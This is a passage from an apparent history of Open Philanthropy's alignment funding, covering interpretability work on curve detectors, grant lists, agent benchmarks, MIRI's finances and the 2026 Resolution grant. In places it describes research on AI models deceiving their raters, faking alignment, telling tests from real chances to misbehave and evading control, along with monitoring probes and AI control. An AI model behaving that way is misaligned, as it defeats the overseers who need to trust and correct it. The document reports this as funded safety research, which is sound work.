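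Olah compared the task with ordinary software engineering. Tests catch only the problems that programmers thought to test for, so programmers rely on reading the code to find the others. He pointed to some evidence that reading a network in the same way could turn up surprises. Researchers studying CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, found neurons related to religion, mental health, pregnancy and other attributes that studies of bias seldom examine. One neuron associated with Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more probable.

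The aspiration was to understand one modern network completely, and Olah proposed three possible standards for this. The first was to have a theory of what every neuron does and show that, if the theories about the previous layer are right, the weights connecting it to each neuron produce the predicted behaviour. The second was to be able to explain every parameter. For instance, the weights that link a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive only at the bottom of the image, because cars have their wheels there. The third was to write a working copy of the network by hand, from the theory alone. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, an image classifier in which they understood about 30% of the neurons.

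Olah named two main obstacles, size and polysemanticity. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Polysemanticity is when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. An auditor can recognise a bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but it is hard to conclude anything if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. Applicants could, for example, investigate whether neurons become less polysemantic as networks grow.

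Shah thought this direction had the most obvious route to making AI safer, especially when a network is deliberately working against its developers. He called it one of the few areas where nearly everyone agreed that further progress was especially valuable.

### The curve detectors

The 50,000-parameter curve circuit in InceptionV1 was the best evidence that such work was possible. The network has a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Cammarata, Goh, Carter, Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). Early neurons detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those. A curve detector has positive weights for short lines that lie along its curve. The same design recurs at every angle, which reduces the amount to understand by a factor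 of about 50.

Olah then made an artificial version by setting the weights by hand. At first he avoided looking at the originals so that he could not copy them. When the team tested both versions on synthetic curves of many sizes and angles, the artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did.

That comparison shows that the two sets of neurons react similarly to curves, but not that the rest of InceptionV1 can use the handwritten ones. The team tested this in a preliminary experiment, which Christiano (2021) described in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. Setting the output of the original curve detectors to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the handwritten version recovered about half of the loss.

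Christiano thought this was the right kind of test. If researchers could replace part of a network with their own version and lose no performance, he would consider that much stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks. But he had several doubts about this instance. The sample was small enough that the result could be noise, although he doubted that all of it was. Recovering half the loss might also be easier than it sounds. A network learns to rely on its neurons, so setting some to zero may do far more damage than training it without them from the start. Even a crude imitation might then repair half of that damage. Curve detectors might also be among the easiest parts of a network to understand.

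Olah had written that researchers had "roughly" met all three of his standards for curve circuits. By Christiano's test, they were about halfway there. Some of the gap arose because the artificial version worked in greyscale and the original in colour, and Christiano expected more effort to give much cleaner results. He recommended finishing the work on curve detectors as a first project for newcomers to applied alignment work. They could replace a neuron with any efficient code, without having to copy the network's structure, and could repeatedly compare their version with the original to learn from the differences.

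Christiano was otherwise enthusiastic about the direction, though he stressed that he was no expert and was writing off the cuff. He was "very scared" of a powerful AI doing something deliberately destructive, and thought that a reasonably complete account of a network's reasoning would give warning of it. He shared Cotra's worry about training models to look good under tools that gave such an account, but still considered the tools extremely useful because developers could use them for warning without training against them.

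Christiano disagreed with Olah mainly about scale. The call expressed particular interest in scaling the methods to larger models, whereas Christiano wanted people to study even smaller pieces and mostly stop worrying about scale. He argued that researchers almost never understood any part of a network well, so they had not yet reached the point where good methods were failing on large models. Once people knew how to do the work well, he thought, they could probably automate the steps. He feared that moving to larger models too early would draw attention to the parts that get easier to interpret with size, while the hardest parts got harder. He was also less troubled by polysemanticity. A single transistor in a computer has no simple meaning either, and he expected many neurons in powerful systems to be like that, though the success with curves suggested that he might be too pessimistic.

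Another reader of the research direction questioned Olah's remark that larger models "often" become better at a task all at once, because they had seen this in only a few of GPT-3's results. A commenter replied with a longer list of examples, including translation and programming.

### Work not tied to deep learning

In August, a commenter on the draft asked whether Open Philanthropy would later request safety research that applied equally well to systems not based on deep learning. The commenter expected that category to include a lot of useful, underfunded work. Bergal and Beckstead's side replied that the call was an experiment and that they did not yet know whether they would make more. They were open to including more general directions and asked for suggestions. They would also fund general work within the directions already listed, but would judge it by how well it dealt with the problems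 of deep learning. The commenter suggested models of AI safety and analyses of failure modes, admitting a bias towards both, but neither became a direction in the final call.

Beckstead and Bergal also acknowledged in a footnote that other approaches might work. Someone might be able to argue from a system's internals, or from how its developers trained it, that its objectives would stay acceptable after people could no longer rate its behaviour. Others might not rely on human feedback at all. Open Philanthropy gave no opinion of the merits of these approaches, but the call did not cover them, so a proposal in agent foundations would have had little chance.

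## The grants of 2022, what they produced, and later funding

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022, three months after applications closed. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients and a total of $16,604,737. That is about $2 million more than MIRI had received in general support from 2016 to 2020.

| Direction | Number | Recipients |
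|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion) |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Enhancing human feedback | 7 | Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts), Victor Veitch (Chicago) |
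| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | David Blei (Columbia), Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford), He He (New York University), Dan Klein (Berkeley), David Krueger (Cambridge), Colin Raffel (North Carolina) |
| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

The list gives no individual sums, so the number of recipients is only a rough guide to how much each direction received. An equal split would be about $690,000 per recipient, within the call's limit of $1 million. Clark's institute is a nonprofit laboratory, and everyone else on the list works at a university or similar academic institute.

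Anyone could have applied, and the first version of the list was less academic than the current one. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* also named 24 recipients then, with a total of $14,459,002, but four of them (Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor) had no institution listed. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy updated the total to $15,700,072. That version leaves out those four people and adds Ganguli, Kang and Krueger. The current version, from May 2025, updates the total again and adds only Belinkov.

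The foundation gave no reason for the increases. It most likely added later awards to the original entry, since new names appeared each time the total rose. If the last increase was all for Belinkov's award, that award was about $900,000. But in every version the foundation wrote only that the recipients "include" the people named, so the four missing individuals may well have kept their grants, and some of the money may have gone to people not named in any version.

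None of the lists describes results. The foundation later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models, which suggests that it liked his work.

### Tests for AI agents

The 2022 grants for measurement went to only two recipients. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy issued a separate call for proposals on measurement, asking for benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well agents built on large language models perform consequential real-world tasks. An agent here is an AI system that can pursue a complex goal with little supervision.

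According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes used two benchmarks funded through the call, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Cybench consists of cybersecurity puzzles that require many steps, the hardest of which take people days. LAB-Bench covers laboratory skills such as designing protocols and reasoning about tables and figures.

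The foundation acknowledged that the tests also had limits. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached human level or better in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, but doesn't directly test whether a model can find the most serious unknown software flaws. A developer may take reassurance from a low score on such a benchmark but can't conclude from a high one that the model could cause a disaster. In 2025 the foundation therefore invited proposals for tests hard enough to provide positive evidence of danger. It wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, and preferred those that someone attempting serious harm would have to complete.

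Two of the benchmark grants also drew criticism from a forum user writing as defun (2024), who objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that the foundation was paying for capabilities. Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated research goal was to build intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for a benchmark of office and programming tasks on the web under Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company developing an open-source software agent.

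Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had said in a webinar that researchers would need to put some effort into making a capable agent, or a benchmark would understate what existing models can do. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement, and the grant descriptions support this, since both are for benchmarks. But the professors' other work made it easy for them to use what they learned to build better agents, and a public benchmark gives every developer a target. Cotra argued in 2021 that alignment funding was unlikely to speed up AI much, but her argument does not settle whether a benchmark that the whole industry can use would do so.

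### The 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a much larger call, a *Request for Proposals* that offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It covered 21 research areas, and grants could range from credits for using a commercial model to funding for a new organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding.

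In 2025 the foundation marked eight research areas as favourites. Most involved experiments on how models misbehave or evade control, including attempts to provoke and study cases where a model pretends to share its trainers' aims so that it can pursue others later. In 2021 Cotra had conceded that her sandwiching projects were not designed to detect a treacherous turn, which involves this kind of deception.

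The known awards under the call include $1,100,000 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, for collaborations with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, reproduces a university announcement of two grants to the computer scientist Huan Sun. The money therefore went to nonprofits as well as professors, but it is unclear from these examples whether the foundation spent the $40 million it had planned.

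In the call, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the research. One was to keep control of AI systems that roughly match human experts, which it thought might exist within a few years. The other concerned systems far beyond human ability. Open Philanthropy expected that many techniques that could make the first kind of system safe would fail on the second, because they depend on the system being unable to outsmart people completely. A sufficiently capable system might deceive its raters or tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. Open Philanthropy did not expect straightforward engineering to solve this and called for "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems".

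Soares had made a similar case to the foundation in 2016, but he was defending a theory of ideal reasoners, whereas the 2025 call was for theory about trained networks. Its topics included why such networks generalise well in some cases and badly in others, and how to use a network's internals to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

### Interpretability after the first ambition

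In 2021, Olah had hoped that researchers would come to understand one modern network completely. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was asking for something more modest. It wrote that interpretability had found few real-world applications and had seldom outperformed methods that treat the model as a black box. Among its research areas on model transparency, it most favoured using knowledge of a network's internals for practical tasks, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. It was willing to fund "useful kludges" as well as attempts at deeper understanding.

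The foundation also wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, by then the most widely studied way of finding the concepts in a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity of the first as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning, which would avoid the polysemanticity that Olah had named as a main obstacle. The foundation also proposed common benchmarks, because it is hard to tell which interpretability method works better without them.

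The call also asked researchers to test how useful probes are for monitoring language models. A probe checks a network's internal activity for signs that the model is doing something subtly harmful. Christiano had wanted interpretability mainly to provide this kind of warning, which a probe can do without explaining every parameter. But a developer who relies on probes has to worry about what they miss, a worry that Olah's standards of complete understanding were meant to remove.

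### MIRI after 2020

The $7.7 million grant of 2020 appears to have been the last large one MIRI received from Open Philanthropy. An earlier version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $14,758,050 from the foundation, within $2,000 of the four general-support grants and the retraining grant combined. A later version lists $15,925,143. The purpose of the additional $1.17 million is unclear, but even if all of it was general support, it was less than MIRI received in each year of the 2017 grant.

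MIRI did not need the money urgently. It had planned a fundraiser for 2024, its first formal one since 2019, but then found that it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). By the time it held one, in December 2025, MIRI had a different purpose from when Open Philanthropy reviewed it. It wanted to hire more people and try various ways of alerting the public to the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (MIRI, 2025).

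The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a further $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures. Together with the fundraiser, the two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name and did not mention Coefficient Giving. His gift may reflect sympathy with MIRI's public warnings, and it does not show that the foundation's staff had come to endorse agent foundations.

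At least one critic has written that MIRI could not get Open Philanthropy's money in these years. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at the foundation, was friendlier to MIRI's new public advocacy than that suggests. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he gave his personal view that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should be encouraged to argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. He also thought that public argument was a small part of what was needed, and that most concrete progress came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. He did not discuss the value of MIRI's mathematics.

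### Whether the foundation starved theory

Other critics were concerned less with MIRI than with theory in general. One of them, commenting on *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, an essay drafted in May 2025 and posted later, accused Open Philanthropy of betting on a plan with a missing step. Developers would first align AI systems of about human ability, using methods that would not work on superintelligence, and then have those systems solve the rest of the problem. The commenter argued that people cannot safely hand over a question they do not understand well enough to state, and that only mathematics and technical philosophy could supply that understanding.

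The commenter thought the foundation preferred experimental work because it could pay academics to do it and could judge the results relatively easily. Cotra had openly given the same two reasons in 2021, though she considered them advantages. According to the commenter, promising people who preferred theory therefore took experimental jobs they believed would not matter, and two had more or less burned out. The foundation was also so large that other donors could get the impression it was already funding enough technical research. The commenter thought its AI safety funding might even be harmful overall, since better-behaved systems are also more useful and could bring superintelligence closer before anyone knew what to ask them.

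The evidence for the effect on careers is anecdotal. The foundation did fund some theory. Muehlhauser said that it had supported the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, which works on mathematical accounts of the knowledge contained in models, and that it would do so again if the centre needed the money. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* records a May 2025 grant of $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require. The 2025 call also included theoretical areas, one of which was a favourite.

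But the call supports a narrower version of the complaint. Open Philanthropy set a "high bar" for three of the 21 areas and advised applicants with other options to avoid them. Two of these, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, were close to what the commenter wanted. An applicant with a theory of how networks learn had a fair chance of funding, much better than that of an applicant who wanted to rethink the whole problem.

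In 2023, other critics had made the opposite complaint, that too many of the few hundred alignment researchers were doing abstract work cut off from real models. They thought alignment would probably advance mostly by experiment, as deep learning had. But they were also dissatisfied with training on human feedback, which they expected to fail once models surpassed their supervisors. They wanted researchers to think carefully about which methods might still work after that point and then test them on existing models. Both groups of critics therefore rejected the idea that methods that work on current systems can simply be applied to future ones.

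### The programme in 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million for theoretical work to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The full commitment is roughly ten times the total awarded through the 2021 call.

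Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, leads the organisation. It plans to combine theory with small and medium-sized experiments, and its interests include agent foundations. One of its aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour under a training method approaches a tolerably low level as training time and data increase. In 2016, an advisor had objected to the same kind of long-run guarantee in *Inductive Coherence*.

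Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not expect to prove them for neural networks. The different kinds of theory are meant to make up for each other's gaps. For example, a proof might show that two AI systems debating before a human judge will settle into honest behaviour if they play the game optimally. That proof is useless if ordinary training never reaches optimal play, so Resolution also wants a theory of what networks actually learn.

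Resolution is attempting this now mainly because AI systems have become able to do mathematics and run experiments. It argues that theory is easier to automate because proofs help check whether the machines have made real progress. It adds that choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current systems lack the judgement of the best researchers, so a correct proof may still be about the wrong thing.

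Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a second grant, an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, establish an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Hemmadi (2026) reported in September that Tsimerman would be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which intends to develop precise ways to quantify AI's risks.

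These grants are part of a large increase in spending. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Resolution's grant is at most about a sixth of the total expected for 2026, and some of it will pay for experiments. Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two years for work that includes AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

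The foundation also decides much faster than it used to. In 2016 Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research before the foundation gave it $500,000. It approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's grant took six weeks. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. In 2016 its advisors thought that if deep learning led to transformative AI early, MIRI's theory might not be useful in time. Resolution says machines may now do enough of the theoretical work in time, but it does not consider any of its individual approaches highly likely to succeed.
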